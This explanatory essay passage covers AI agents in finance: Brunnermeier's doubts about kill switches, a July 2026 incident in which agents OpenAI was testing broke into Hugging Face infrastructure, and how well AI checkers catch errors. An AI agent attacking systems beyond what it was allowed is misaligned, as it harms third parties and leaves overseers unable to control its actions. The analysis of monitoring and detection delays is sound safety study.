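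*Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (2026), which the Princeton economist Markus Brunnermeier wrote for the Federal Reserve's annual Jackson Hole conference, considers how AI agents differ from older trading programs. People wrote the rules of the program that sold E-minis in 2010, so investigators could read them afterwards. An AI agent learns its rules from data, and people may be unable to translate those rules into ideas they understand, while the agent may have learned a great deal about how people think.

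Brunnermeier argues that in that situation circuit breakers and kill switches are "partly an illusion". A halt helps less if people cannot use the time to find out why the agents are selling, though it still lets buyers gather. He would divide markets into segments and keep a part that people can run without AI. This resembles Ando and Simon's building, where insulation between the rooms gives each one time to settle. Brunnermeier calls his proposals speculative and thinks the benefits of AI in finance probably outweigh the risks.

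### Nine days in July

An incident in July 2026 shows how long it can take to trace agents' actions to their source. Agents that OpenAI was testing broke into part of the infrastructure at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | The agents carry out the attack |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses it |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible |
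| 21 July | OpenAI reports this publicly |

The first three dates come from OpenAI's August 2026 technical report and press coverage of it, and the last comes from Brunnermeier. Nine days passed between the first action and OpenAI's discovery of the source. At one step every ten seconds, an agent could take about 26,000 steps in the three days of the attack.

The long delay in tracing the agents was a problem, as well as their speed. Human intruders who took three days over the same attack would also have finished a week before anyone identified them, and the agents would still have had enough time at half their speed. If OpenAI had known on the first day, it could have tried to stop the agents while they were still at work.

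The dates do not show when Hugging Face first noticed the attack, since companies often investigate an attack before disclosing it. One incident is also not enough to show how long such delays usually last.

### Can AI correct problems faster?

AI might shorten delays like this one. A program can read activity logs continuously and compare the records of thousands of agents much faster than a person could. Agents might therefore make a system more stable if they improved detection more than they sped up the problems. Brunnermeier expects AI to improve fraud detection, financial supervision and the analysis of crises, but he does not test this prediction.

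The best experimental support comes from the radio network, where the arbiter nearly eliminated the swings in the cap. It could keep up with the agents because its checks took almost no time and approved changes reached the base station in about a quarter of a second. But the arbiter was a small program with three fixed rules, so the experiment shows that automatic correction can work, not that the corrector needs AI.

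The software company that He and colleagues studied provides weaker evidence about AI itself. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise as AI reviews spread, but the company changed so much at once that nobody can tell how much the reviews contributed to that result. Itkin's larger fact-checking experiment cannot isolate the effect of its checker either, because the checker was on in every run.

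A better test would run the same agents with a slow checker, a fast checker and no checker, and measure how far an error spreads in each case. It would also have to count false alarms, since people may turn off a checker that stops harmless work too often.

Danielsson and Uthemann point out that financial crises are rare and differ from each other, so machine learning has little to learn from. Card fraud happens every day, so a program can study millions of examples and quickly find out whether its warnings were right. A program that watches for market crashes has only a handful of examples, from markets that have since changed. AI will therefore probably speed up the correction of common faults well before it does the same for crises.

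A checker may also share the weaknesses of the agents it supervises. In Itkin's experiment, the checker was another copy of the model that had produced the answers, although it could consult a reference text. If a flaw in a model makes an agent misread a document, a second copy may misread it the same way, however quickly it responds. A company can reduce this risk by checking with a different model, or with a fixed rule where one is enough.
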